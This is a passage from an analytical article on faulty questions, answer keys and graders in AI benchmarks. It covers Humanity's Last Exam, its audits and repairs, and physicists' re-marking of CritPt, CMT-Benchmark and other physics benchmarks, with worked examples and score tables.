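More generally, let e be the share of submissions with wrong keys, s the share of sound questions that the filter removes because models solve them, and m the share of faulty questions that it removes because models happen to match the wrong key. The faulty share after filtering is

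e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − s)].

With m set to zero, it varies as follows:

| Wrong keys among submissions | Models solve 50% of sound questions | Models solve 90% | Models solve 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 17% | 67% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |

An exam filtered against stronger models would therefore contain a larger share of errors, if its writers were equally careful and their questions equally hard. Filtering against several models has a similar effect, because a sound question is kept only if all of them answer it wrongly.

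Models do sometimes match wrong answer keys. If they matched 20% of them, as random guessing among five options would, the 34% in the example would fall to 30%. If they matched half, it would fall to 21%.

HLE's own numbers allow a rough estimate of the effect. If each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question, about 19% of questions passed, and the filter would have multiplied the share with wrong keys by about 5.4, turning 5% into 27%. But writers could change a question and try again, so there were probably fewer separate questions. If they averaged two attempts per question, 5% would have become about 13%.

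Being able to try again also affects how people write questions. The organisers encouraged writers to change a question, for instance by adding options, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This is sensible because it removes lucky guesses. However, if models can solve a sound question, its writer has to keep changing it, and each change may introduce an ambiguity. Writers who have made a mistake see every model fail and may take that as a sign of a good question.

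The calculation shows that a low error rate among question writers doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the finished exam. We can't conclude from it that a third of HLE is wrong, because nobody knows the error rate among the original submissions, and human reviewers checked the questions after the filter.

### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, published an audit of the answers to HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. An AI agent searched the scientific literature for evidence for and against each answer, and human experts assessed the results. FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts 29 ± 3.7% of the answers. It also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology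 answers are wrong*.

The margin of 3.7 points equals one standard error for a sample of about 150 questions. This suggests that the experts judged roughly half of the 321 questions and FutureHouse extrapolated from those. If so, the 95% interval is about 22% to 36%.

One disputed question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson, a synthetic element first made that year. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and each lasted around a millisecond, so at almost any moment in 2002 the Earth contained none. Chemists also expect it to be solid at room temperature and fairly reactive, which makes "noble gas" a doubtful description. Metacelsus, in an online comment on FutureHouse's report *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, took the question as a sign that writers had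 aimed for "gotchas" rather than depth. That is one reader's opinion, but the filter and the prizes did reward questions of this kind.

Another question is about what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating, and its answer involves a New Zealand species. One critic objected that nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand. Another reader replied, citing an encyclopedia of insects, that people introduced snakeflies there around 1900 but the insects did not become established. The first objection was therefore too strong, though the answer key still looks doubtful.

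The organisers made a similar point in their reply. They commissioned their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Several reviewers looked at the questions, and the question writers could respond to objections. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed. When the organisers counted a question as flawed if even one expert objected, the figure rose to 25%, which is within the sampling error of FutureHouse's estimate.

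They gave two further reasons for the gap. Some questions draw on their writers' own experiments, so a reviewer may find no published support for a correct answer. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, but some outside reviewers had looked for sources to support an answer as if the questions were open-ended.

The second reason is fair where a question clearly asks for the best available option. The first is a weaker defence of the exam. A writer may well have an unpublished result that overturns the literature, but then a model that knows the literature thoroughly loses the mark, and outsiders can't tell whether it deserved to. Allowing authors to respond brings in the people who know the questions best, but they also have a prize or a co-authorship at stake.

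The estimates of 18% and 29% measure slightly different things. The organisers counted answers that experts still disputed after discussion, while FutureHouse counted answers that published work contradicts. The samples also differed, since the organisers included health questions.

The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam, which would put about 385 of the 2,500 questions in dispute. They first had students from leading American universities solve a sample of questions in full, then removed or revised other questions with the same kinds of fault, such as reliance on rounded numbers. The estimate comes from a second audit on a new sample. The published paper gives that sample as 200 questions, for which the 95% interval would be about 10% to 20%, while Phan and colleagues give 300 in the preprint.

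The organisers say this rate of disagreement is in line with other well-known machine-learning benchmarks. But the benchmarks they cite mostly test reading, everyday inference or the description of pictures, where people can reasonably differ. HLE's questions are supposed to have unambiguous answers that experts accept, so the same rate is a more serious problem for HLE.

These estimates also indicate roughly how much human review could have helped. If 34% of the questions were faulty after the filter, as in the worked example, and 15.4% were faulty at the end, then a faulty question was about a third as likely as a sound one to survive the later checks. If the final figure was 29%, a faulty question was more than three-quarters as likely to survive, and the checks did little to reduce the error rate.

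### Repairing the exam: HLE-Verified

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to check and repair all 2,500 questions. They work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen language models, and tested Qwen models on the revised benchmark.

In the first stage, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and large disagreement with the answer key was treated as a warning sign. Experts at Alibaba then made the decision, accepting 668 questions (27%) without changes.

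The second stage covered questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science that looked faulty but repairable. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and a final group of experts chose or combined them. The repairs were meant to preserve what each question tested. This produced 1,143 repaired questions (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) are marked "uncertain" because experts could not agree or because the project lacked the specialists or sources to check them. Many engineering and humanities questions are in this group, so the label often reflects the limits of the reviewers rather than a known fault.

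Many of the 1,143 repairs were to items whose question and answer were fine but whose written solution had a gap. Such gaps don't affect a model's score, so the repairs do not mean that 46% of the answer keys were wrong. Defective answers were usually wrong rather than incomplete or badly formatted. The share that were wrong was 97% in biology and medicine and 89% in mathematics. Defects in the question text were often notational, especially in computer science, where 95% were formatting errors.

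One medical question described a complete oculomotor palsy, a failure of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original answer key gave the site of the damage as the reticular formation, a network of cells running through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

Another repair is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a fast language model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips perform the two calculations differently, which produces small numerical discrepancies. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, as the theory implies. But an engineer who had run this test might well prefer the original answer. The repair replaced a question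 about practice with one about theory, or at least settled an ambiguity that the question text should have settled.

The team then tested models on the text-only questions, averaging scores over five runs. Scores are percentages, and the last two columns cover only questions whose text or answer the team had repaired.

| Model | Original exam | HLE-Verified | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
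|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

On the whole exam, every model gained between 8 and 12 points, and the order stayed the same apart from a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On the repaired questions alone, however, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. The errors therefore lowered every model's score considerably but hardly changed the overall ranking. This makes the original exam more reliable for judging which of two models is better than for judging how much either can do.

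The table can also be used to estimate the share of questions that had a repair that could affect scores. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, this share equals the gain on the whole exam divided by the gain on the repaired questions. The result is 26% for five of the seven models, and 24% and 29% for the other two. These estimates are well above the organisers' 15.4%, but they include corrections of notation that may not have misled anyone.

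Grok 4.1's score on the questions whose text and answers stayed the same works out at about 24%, compared with 43% on the repaired ones. DeepSeek V3.2's works out at about 31%, compared with 47%. For the weaker models, the repaired questions were much easier than the rest of the exam.

Adversarial filtering would produce this pattern. A sound question could get into HLE only if it was hard, but a question with a wrong answer key could get in even if it was easy. Once someone corrects the key, the question is no harder than an ordinary submission.

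The repairs may also have raised scores by favouring answers that models commonly give, whether or not those answers were right. Models proposed some of the repairs, using prompts that included earlier model responses, and the experts at the final stage may have tended to accept such answers. Zhai and colleagues say that they used models only as supporting evidence and left decisions to experts. Both effects may be present, and the scores can't be used to separate them. There is no evidence in the scores that the repairs favoured Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which gained less overall than four of its six competitors.

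Wrong answer keys also made models look more overconfident than they were. Models taking HLE must state their confidence in each answer, and the organisers present confident wrong answers as a weakness of current models. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100) fell from 63 to 28, because many of its confident answers had been right. Correcting faulty question texts also raised the models' average confidence by about 2 to 11 points, so unusually low confidence might help testers find badly worded questions.

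### HLE-Diamond and current scores

The organisers later produced HLE-Diamond, a successor with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, by cleaning and refining the original questions with input from researchers in the relevant fields. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives HLE-Diamond a weight of 10% in its overall index of model ability and no longer includes the original exam.

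Artificial Analysis gives models no tools, uses a language model to compare each response with the reference answer, and reports separate scores for reasoning and knowledge. Of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions, 272 have images, and models that cannot process images must answer those from the text alone. Its tests of the original exam used only the 2,158 questions without images, so a model's scores on the two versions are not comparable. A higher score on HLE-Diamond could reflect more accurate answer keys, a different mix of questions or a better model.

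On the original exam, o1 scored 8.0% at release and GPT-4o 2.7%. The organisers had used both models to filter the questions, which largely explains their low scores. They warn that small differences between scores near zero are weak evidence of progress. GPT-5 reached 25.3% in 2025, and by early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 40.4% on the text-only questions and 48.2% on HLE-Verified. Developers have since released several stronger models, so these figures understate what the best models can now do. Answers to the public questions have appeared online, which makes later scores harder to interpret. Scale Labs, which runs an official leaderboard, groups models by whether their differences are statistically significant instead of ranking them by raw score.

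The original exam has a ceiling well below 100%. The HLE-Verified scores imply that 26% of the questions had faulty text or answers. If so, a model that got all the others right, and matched Gemini 3 Pro's pre-repair accuracy on the faulty ones, would score about 79%. The organisers expected models to reach such a ceiling and planned to replace the fixed set with HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version.

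### Obscure facts and reasoning

Even if its answer key had no errors, HLE would combine different abilities in one score. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The answer has to come from dissecting the bird or reading an account by someone who did, because nobody can derive the number from general principles. A correct answer is useful evidence that a model's knowledge extends to an obscure part of anatomy, but it isn't evidence that the model understands how birds fly.

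A chemistry question shows a chain-like molecule that folds up, in three steps, into a derivative of endiandric acid, a natural product with several fused rings, and asks what type of ring-forming reaction occurs at each step. A chemist can work this out by counting the electrons that take part. When heat closes a ring, the ends of the chain rotate in the same direction if four or eight electrons are involved, and in opposite directions if six are. But the endiandric acids are a famous example in organic chemistry courses, so a well-read student, or a model, could remember the answer instead of working it out.

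The organisers found that models were more accurate when they wrote longer responses, up to about 16,000 tokens (pieces of words), after which accuracy fell. Extra thinking would probably help little if the exam tested only recall, but this result doesn't show that extra thinking helped, because it compares responses of different lengths to different questions. Models may write moderately long responses to mathematics problems that they can solve, and very long ones when they can't find an answer.

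A model can't have memorised the result of an unpublished experiment, so a correct answer to a question based on one might show that the model can predict the outcome of an experiment. That is closer to understanding than anything else HLE tests. But the answer keys for these questions are the hardest to check.

HLE-Diamond's division of questions into reasoning and knowledge is therefore an improvement, although the endiandric acid question shows that the two categories can overlap. With separate scores, a developer can see when a model has improved only on the knowledge questions, which the combined score would not show.

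The mix of subjects also limits what an overall score shows about science. Mathematics makes up 41% of the original exam, compared with 11% for biology and medicine, 9% for physics and 7% for chemistry. A model could gain many points by getting better at mathematics without learning any chemistry. The exam has only about 175 chemistry questions, so a chemistry score of 40% has a standard error of 3.7 points even if the answer key contains no errors.

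The organisers say a high score would show advanced scientific knowledge and expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not be enough to show that a model can do research on its own.

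## Physics benchmarks re-marked by physicists

Physics is a small part of Humanity's Last Exam, but it also has several benchmarks of its own, and leading models have scored poorly on the hardest of them. In September 2026 a team of physicists, most of them at Yale, re-marked six physics benchmarks and concluded that the low scores came mainly from faulty questions, answer keys and graders. Their evidence is much stronger for some benchmarks than for others.

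### CritPt and CMT-Benchmark

CritPt (Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test) tests models on problems from physicists' own research. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, presented 71 challenges from more than 50 physicists, in fields from condensed matter to string theory. They compare the difficulty to a warm-up exercise that a supervisor might give a new graduate student. Each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work, usually with three or more rounds of revision, and physicists in closely related areas reviewed it. The problems are new, and all but one of the solutions are secret, so models have had little chance to memorise the answers.

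The writers also tried to make the answers impossible to guess. Physics problems often have answers such as 0, 1/2 or π, which a model might give without a valid derivation, so CritPt's problems have less predictable answers. The one public example concerns a code that stores two logical qubits (the basic units of quantum information) in four physical ones, so that a quantum computer can detect errors. Each two-qubit operation goes wrong with probability p. The task is to find, as a function of p, how close the final state is to the intended one after the user discards every run with a detected error. The answer is 1 minus a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials, with coefficients such as 253952/50625.

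Each challenge also comes with two to four checkpoints, which are mostly easier sub-questions. One checkpoint uses a circuit with two such operations, each of which has probability p of going wrong, in one of 15 equally likely ways. Twelve of the 15 spoil the state, so the answer is (1 − 12p/15)².

A program marks the answers. The model first solves the problem in ordinary prose and formulas, then copies its final answer into a Python template. The program checks whether numbers fall within a tolerance that the experts chose, uses algebra software to test whether two formulas are equivalent, and runs more complicated expressions on test cases. If an answer has several parts, the model gets credit only if every part is correct.

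GPT-5, the best model in the first tests, solved 5.7% of the challenges on average, 10.6% when it could run code, and 12.6% when it could also search the web. Zhu and colleagues concluded that models were far from solving unseen research problems at the level of a junior researcher. By late November 2026 the top score on the original challenges was 35.7%, from Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*. Epoch AI attributes the very low scores to the benchmark's difficulty.

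CMT-Benchmark, by Haining Pan and colleagues, is smaller and narrower. Its 50 questions, also from experts, are all in condensed matter theory, which studies how large numbers of interacting particles behave in materials. Some answers are numbers or multiple-choice selections. Others are formulas, some of which contain quantum operators. Multiplying operators in a different order can change the result, so a grader that freely reorders them would make mistakes.

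A long formula or a number to three decimal places is hard to guess, but it depends on every convention behind it, such as the choice of sign or unit. If a question leaves out a convention, it might not be possible to work out a material's exact energy, but it would still be possible to work out whether the material conducts electricity.

### How the audit worked

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that models did badly on physics benchmarks, even though physicists who used them in their work described them as strong and models had helped to settle open problems in mathematics. The core team includes two people from Jump Trading Group, a trading firm that also helped fund the research.

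Three of the six benchmarks draw on existing exercises and exams: UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench goes up to Physics Olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics contains more advanced problems. The other three, CritPt, CMT-Benchmark and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), consist of new questions from experts. The team used only text questions with definite answers. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

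The auditors labelled each case a benchmark error, a grader error or a model error, as in the ammonia example. A missing assumption counted as a benchmark error only if the answer depended on it and a reader couldn't infer it from the question.

On four of the benchmarks, the auditors checked only questions for which the original grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. The model had up to five attempts at each HLE-Physics and PHYBench question, and one attempt at each question in random samples of 100 from UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed every question they took on, regardless of the model's answers.

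Physics PhD students audited the failed questions on those four benchmarks. They saw the question, the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary review by an AI system. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failed questions, and one person reviewed each of the other 54. The pairs chose the same label 71% of the time, and a third review settled the disagreements. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, one specialist reviewed each question.

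The team removed questions from the first four benchmarks if the auditors found a benchmark error in them. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the specialist repaired such questions where possible by correcting the answer or adding an assumption, and dropped the rest.

| Benchmark | Questions tried | Marked wrong | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
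| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 rejections, about 5%, were labelled model errors, but some of the other 238 answers may also have been wrong. Benchmark error takes precedence over the other labels, so an auditor who found a faulty question did not have to decide whether the model had solved it. The labels do show that the model was right in the 95 cases of grader error. Ansari and colleagues say it was also right in many cases where the reference solution was wrong, but they don't say how many.

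There may have been more model errors among the 56 cases where reviewers disagreed. In 22 of them, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. Even if all 22 were model errors, the total would be at most 34, or 14% of the rejections. This assumes that reviewers were right when they agreed, but both had read the same AI-written review, which could have pushed them towards the same mistake.

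### Examples of grader and benchmark errors

In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls of weight P touch each other on a smooth table, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball rests on top, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope. The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the top ball pushes on each lower ball with a force of P/√6, whose horizontal component is P/(3√2). The rope pulls each lower ball inwards with a force of √3T. These two horizontal forces balance, so T = P/(3√6), which was GPT-5.6-Sol's answer. The answer key has T = √6P/18, which is the same fraction with the top and bottom multiplied by √6.

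*PHYBench* introduced a grader called Expression Edit Distance, which can give a formula partial credit. This lets a small set of questions distinguish between models more precisely. But the model's formula for the rope scored zero, so it would have failed even with a low pass mark.

Errors of this kind can also change which model looks better. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5% on PHYBench and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%. When a language model graded the answers and the faulty questions were removed, both scored about 90%. Most of the 20-point gap therefore had little to do with physics, which makes it what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. Much of it probably came from differences in how the models write formulas.

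PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both use rule-based graders, account for 88 of the 95 grader errors. The auditors found only four on HLE-Physics, where a language model already did the marking. In one of those four, the tested model gave the force between the ends of a polymer a minus sign to indicate attraction, while the answer key gave only the magnitude.

Some benchmark errors are simple slips. One HLE-Physics question describes four stars seen by two observers in relative motion. The first observer sees the same angle between every pair of stars, while the second sees a 90° angle between stars 1 and 2 and a 135° angle between star 3 and each of those two. The question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ is the angle the second observer sees between stars 1 and 4, and θ₃₄ is the angle between stars 3 and 4.

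When an observer's motion changes, the quantity 1 − cos θ for a pair of stars changes by one factor for each star. In the following expression every star appears once above the line and once below, so the factors cancel:

(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) / [(1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)].

This quantity equals 1 for the first observer, so it also equals 1 for the second. The answer is (1 − cos 90°)/(1 − cos 135°) = 2 − √2, which matches GPT-5.6-Sol's answer. The answer key gives −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. The question's writer got the algebra right but made an arithmetic mistake in the last line.

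Other faults are harder to spot. CritPt's challenge 44 concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which quantum spins (tiny magnets) sit at the corners of a honeycomb and the direction of each bond determines how its two spins interact. Every interaction has strength 1. The solver must find how many lowest-energy states a small lattice has, how many of them are in the flux-free sector, and their energy to three decimal places.

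The challenge doesn't give the Hamiltonian, the formula for the energy. Physicists may describe a spin with Pauli matrices (values ±1) or spin operators (values ±1/2). Each interaction multiplies two of these, so energies in the two conventions differ by a factor of four. A model that uses the wrong convention loses all credit, even if it counts the states correctly. The auditor added a Hamiltonian with Pauli matrices and did not change the questions.

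The repair does not make the physics easier. It may not have been essential, because Alexei Kitaev's original formulation uses Pauli matrices and a specialist who had to guess would probably choose them. The missing formula is a real defect in the question, but it lowers a model's score only if the model and the hidden answer use different conventions.

### How much of the rise comes from better marking

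Ansari and colleagues then retested the models, grading every benchmark with a language-model grader adapted from HLE. They report mean@4, the average accuracy over four attempts, and pass@4, the share of questions a model solves in at least one of four attempts. The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's mean@4, except that the first CritPt score averages five attempts. The last column gives the average number of accepted answers, calculated by multiplying each score by the number of questions.

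| Benchmark | Questions, before and after | Score, before and after | Accepted answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0%, 92.1% | 83.0, 75.5 |
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5%, 90.2% | 26.5, 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0%, 94.6% | 13.0, 70.0 |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3%, 78.7% | 95.5, 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0%, 87.2% | 30.5, 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3%, 87.5% | 22.6, 47.3 |

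On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the number of accepted answers rose by more than 50 even though the sets contained fewer problems. The new grader accepted correct answers that the old ones had rejected, so the old scores were much too low. But these benchmarks draw on public material, so a model may have been trained on some of the problems.

GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit only because 86 questions were removed. The number of accepted answers fell slightly. Of the 116 questions that remained, the model had already given an accepted answer to 104 in the run used to select questions for the audit. The corrected pass@4 of 91.4% is therefore close to what the selection alone would produce (104 of 116 is 90%). The same is true of UGPhysics, where the model had already passed 78 of the 82 remaining questions.

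Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after the removals come from different sets of questions, but argue that the removed questions are not simply the ones the model can't do, since it often solved them correctly and the answer key was wrong. That is a fair answer if the auditors' labels are right, but the argument then depends entirely on those labels, and the new score adds very little to it.

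The auditors seem to have judged HLE-Physics strictly. They found faults in 86 of 202 questions, or 43%, without looking at any that the model had passed. HLE's organisers estimated that experts dispute 15.4% of the answers in the whole exam, and the scores in *HLE-Verified* imply that about 26% of the exam's questions had faulty text or answers. Physics questions may be faulty more often than those in other subjects, but if only 26% of them were faulty, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the rest would be about 61%.

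Auditing only the questions a model got wrong also misses every faulty question where its answer matched the key. CMT-Benchmark gives an idea of how common such matches are, because experts reviewed all 50 of its questions. They found faults in 30, yet the original marking accepted 30.5 answers on average. Even if the model got all 20 sound questions right, it must have matched the key on an average of at least 10.5 of the faulty ones, or 35%. Such matches are unsurprising when the fault is a missing convention that a reader can guess.

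If GPT-5.6-Sol matched faulty keys in HLE-Physics at the same rate, the audit would have missed about 46 of them, and the model's score on the sound questions could be as low as 65%. The true effect is probably smaller, partly because HLE's organisers had used adversarial filtering, which removes faulty questions whose keys models match. Fable 5 (an Anthropic model) and Gemini 3.1 Pro also appear to have matched only about 7 of the 86 rejected keys each, judging by how many accepted answers they lost when the team removed those questions. At that rate, GPT-5.6-Sol's score would be about 77%. That these two models matched so few of the 86 keys is also some evidence that the keys were wrong, although hard questions could produce a similar pattern.

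CMT-Benchmark provides the cleanest comparison of the six. The auditors reviewed every question, repaired 29 and dropped only one, and the team used the same grader before and after. GPT-5.6-Sol gained about 12 accepted answers, and the five other models tested gained between 16 and 32 percentage points.

The main doubt is whether the repairs made the questions easier. Ansari and colleagues say they changed only what was necessary for a unique answer, but accept that this involves judgement. One question asks which statements about a row of spins in a magnetic field are true. One of the statements is that the correlation between two spins falls towards zero as the distance between them grows. This is false as written, because the field tilts all the spins the same way however far apart they are. The original answer key counted it as true, but GPT-5.6-Sol left it out of its answer.

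The auditor made the statement true by replacing the correlation with the "connected" correlation, which subtracts that shared tilt. The question's writer probably meant the connected correlation. But a solver who forgets about the shared tilt would get the original question wrong, if it were marked correctly, and the repaired one right.

### Why CritPt is harder to judge

CritPt had the largest increase of any expert-written benchmark. The auditors could not see the official answers, so they worked out their own for 56 of the 70 challenges. They found faults in 21, repaired 19 of them and dropped the other two.

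The repairs made little difference to the score. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 unrepaired challenges when graded against the auditors' answers. After the repairs and the removal of two challenges, it scored 87.5% on the remaining 54, a gain of about one accepted answer. Most of the rise from 32.3% must therefore come from something else. The auditors covered only some of the challenges, the model had different tools, and the answer key and grader were new.

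The choice of challenges can't explain much, because even if the 56 included every challenge that GPT-5.6-Sol had originally solved, its original score on them would be only 40%.

The difference in tools matters more. The 32.3% comes from Artificial Analysis, which ran the original challenges without an agent harness (software that lets a model work in steps and use tools), whereas in the audit GPT-5.6-Sol worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026), which divides a physics problem among several specialised agents, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's CritPt score from 17.7% to 31.4%, a rough measure of what such a set-up can add.

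But in the Yale tests Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools, and its score still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%. Even if all its original successes were among the 54 final challenges, its original score on those challenges would have been only 23%. That leaves a rise of more than 30 points to be explained by the new answers, the new grader and the repairs.

Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, citing the grader errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. This is plausible, but they can't confirm it because the official grading server reports only total scores. CritPt's grader is also more elaborate than theirs, using algebra software and test cases to recognise equivalent answers. Some official answers may be wrong or use an unstated convention, and some of the auditors' own answers may be wrong in the same way as the model's.

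The last possibility depends on how the auditors used AI. Under the protocol for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, reviewers were asked to outline their own approach before reading a reference solution, though CritPt's auditors had no reference solutions to read. Reviewers could also use AI tools, as long as they independently verified the results. The appendix describes the final reference solutions as "made or verified by human domain experts", which could include derivations that a model wrote and an expert checked. Ansari and colleagues don't report how often that happened, which models the auditors used, or how long they spent on each challenge. Some reliance on models would be unsurprising, because working out 56 research-level answers by hand is a lot of work and only one specialist handled each challenge.

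If an auditor accepted a wrong derivation from a model, the answer key would contain that model's mistake, and a similar model would get credit for repeating it. A better test would have two specialists solve each challenge without AI and compare their answers before seeing any model's response.

CritPt's hard-to-guess answers offer some protection, because two solvers who make unrelated mistakes will hardly ever arrive at the same ratio of fifth-degree polynomials. Fable 5, from a different company, matched the auditors' answers 78.2% of the time, so any shared mistakes would have to be ones that models from both companies make. The models could still share a choice of convention, or an assumption that fails in an unusual case.

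The auditors also left 14 challenges unexamined because they lacked experts in the right fields, and Ansari and colleagues say the score on the full set is unknown. Assuming the auditors' answers are right, GPT-5.6-Sol's corrected score would be about 69% even if it failed all 14, still more than twice its original score.

### Corrections by other groups

Anthropic had CritPt corrected separately. According to Ansari and colleagues, the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes expert corrections to 31 problem statements. On the corrected version, Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts. The model, corrections and grader all differ from those Yale used, so the closeness to Yale's 87.5% is partly a coincidence. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in a high score. Still, it is useful to know that a second group of experts found many faulty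 problem statements.

The CritPt team has since released CritPt v2. Working with other physicists, and this time with access to the official answers, the team reviewed the challenges and corrected errors, typos and underspecified statements. It also made the grader more robust, and in November 2026 Artificial Analysis regraded every model's answers to the new version.

Models take CritPt v2 in an offline environment where they can run code, with up to 50 turns per challenge. When it came out, seven frontier models each solved the same 30 of the 70 challenges in all five attempts, so each scored at least 43%. That is above the best score on the original, though some of the difference comes from the tools. Because 43% is a minimum, a true score near 88% is possible but unconfirmed.

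Artificial Analysis excludes those 30 challenges from its overall index and uses the other 40 as a "hard subset". This makes it easier to separate the strongest models but, like HLE's filter, it concentrates any remaining errors. Four faulty challenges would make up 6% of the full set and probably 10% of the hard subset.

The Yale auditors found problems in 21 of CritPt's 56 challenges, or 38%, which is in line with other difficult tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Forty hours of work per challenge did not prevent the errors in CritPt. If a question fails to state a convention that physicists in the field use every day, both its writer and its reviewer may miss the omission. Keeping the answers secret also prevents outsiders from reporting wrong ones.

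SciCode, another science benchmark, asks models to write programs for scientific calculations. Its grader runs each program on tests, so a model can write a formula in any form that produces the right numbers. A correct program will still fail if the expected numbers are wrong or the instructions leave out something that affects them. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), by Sihan Hu and colleagues, reports that scores rose substantially after experts corrected the benchmark, as Ansari and colleagues note. Artificial Analysis has dropped SciCode from its index, and its *AI Model Evaluations* page lists the benchmark as "under review" without giving a reason.

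### What GPT-5.6-Sol still got wrong

GPT-5.6-Sol gave at most one accepted answer in four attempts at each of 45 questions across the six corrected benchmarks, and 19 of those questions were in HLE-Physics. Ansari and colleagues looked for patterns in these failures.

Sometimes the model did the physics correctly and then answered a different question. One problem was to add the symmetry factors of three diagrams, which are numbers that correct for counting equivalent arrangements more than once. In all four attempts the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192. It then reported the sum of their reciprocals, about 0.09. Physicists usually divide by these factors, so the model seems to have given the quantity they would normally calculate next.

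In other cases, the model's answer held for only part of the range the question allowed. One CMT-Benchmark question includes the case in which electrons can't hop between sites. The electrons can still form pairs, but the pairs can't move, so the system isn't a superconductor. In all four attempts, the model accepted the claim that the system was superconducting. A physicist might consider this case a technicality, but a careful one would check it.

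The model also applied correct results where they did not hold. In one problem, a projectile explodes in flight. The fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path, and the model applied this rule to the places where the fragments land. But the rule relates the fragments' positions at the same moment, and they may land at different times. In three of four attempts at another problem, the model copied a minus sign from a published paper about a related but different quantity.

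The last two kinds of failure resemble the piston version of the ammonia question. The model can reproduce the rule but doesn't check whether its conditions are met, so a physicist using its answers would have to. Such failures are uncommon on these benchmarks, but they are closer to a lack of understanding than a missing fact is.

Ansari and colleagues also tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using the kind of set-up that had worked on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than on mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems. This is weaker evidence than the audit because Ansari and colleagues don't name the problems or say how long the agents ran. They also cite cases in which models helped derive new physics with an expert's guidance or an outside check on the result.

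A benchmark question specifies the system to study and the quantity to calculate, and a well-repaired one also includes every assumption the answer depends on. A physicist working on an open problem has to choose all of these, and may find out only much later that one of those choices was wrong.

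## FrontierMath: checking expert answers with models, referees and proof software

The 42% error rate in Epoch AI's FrontierMath is slightly higher than CritPt's, even though answer keys in mathematics should be easier to check than those in physics. Mathematicians can settle whether an answer is right by proof, without relying on measurements that might be disputed.

### Why the errors were hard to see

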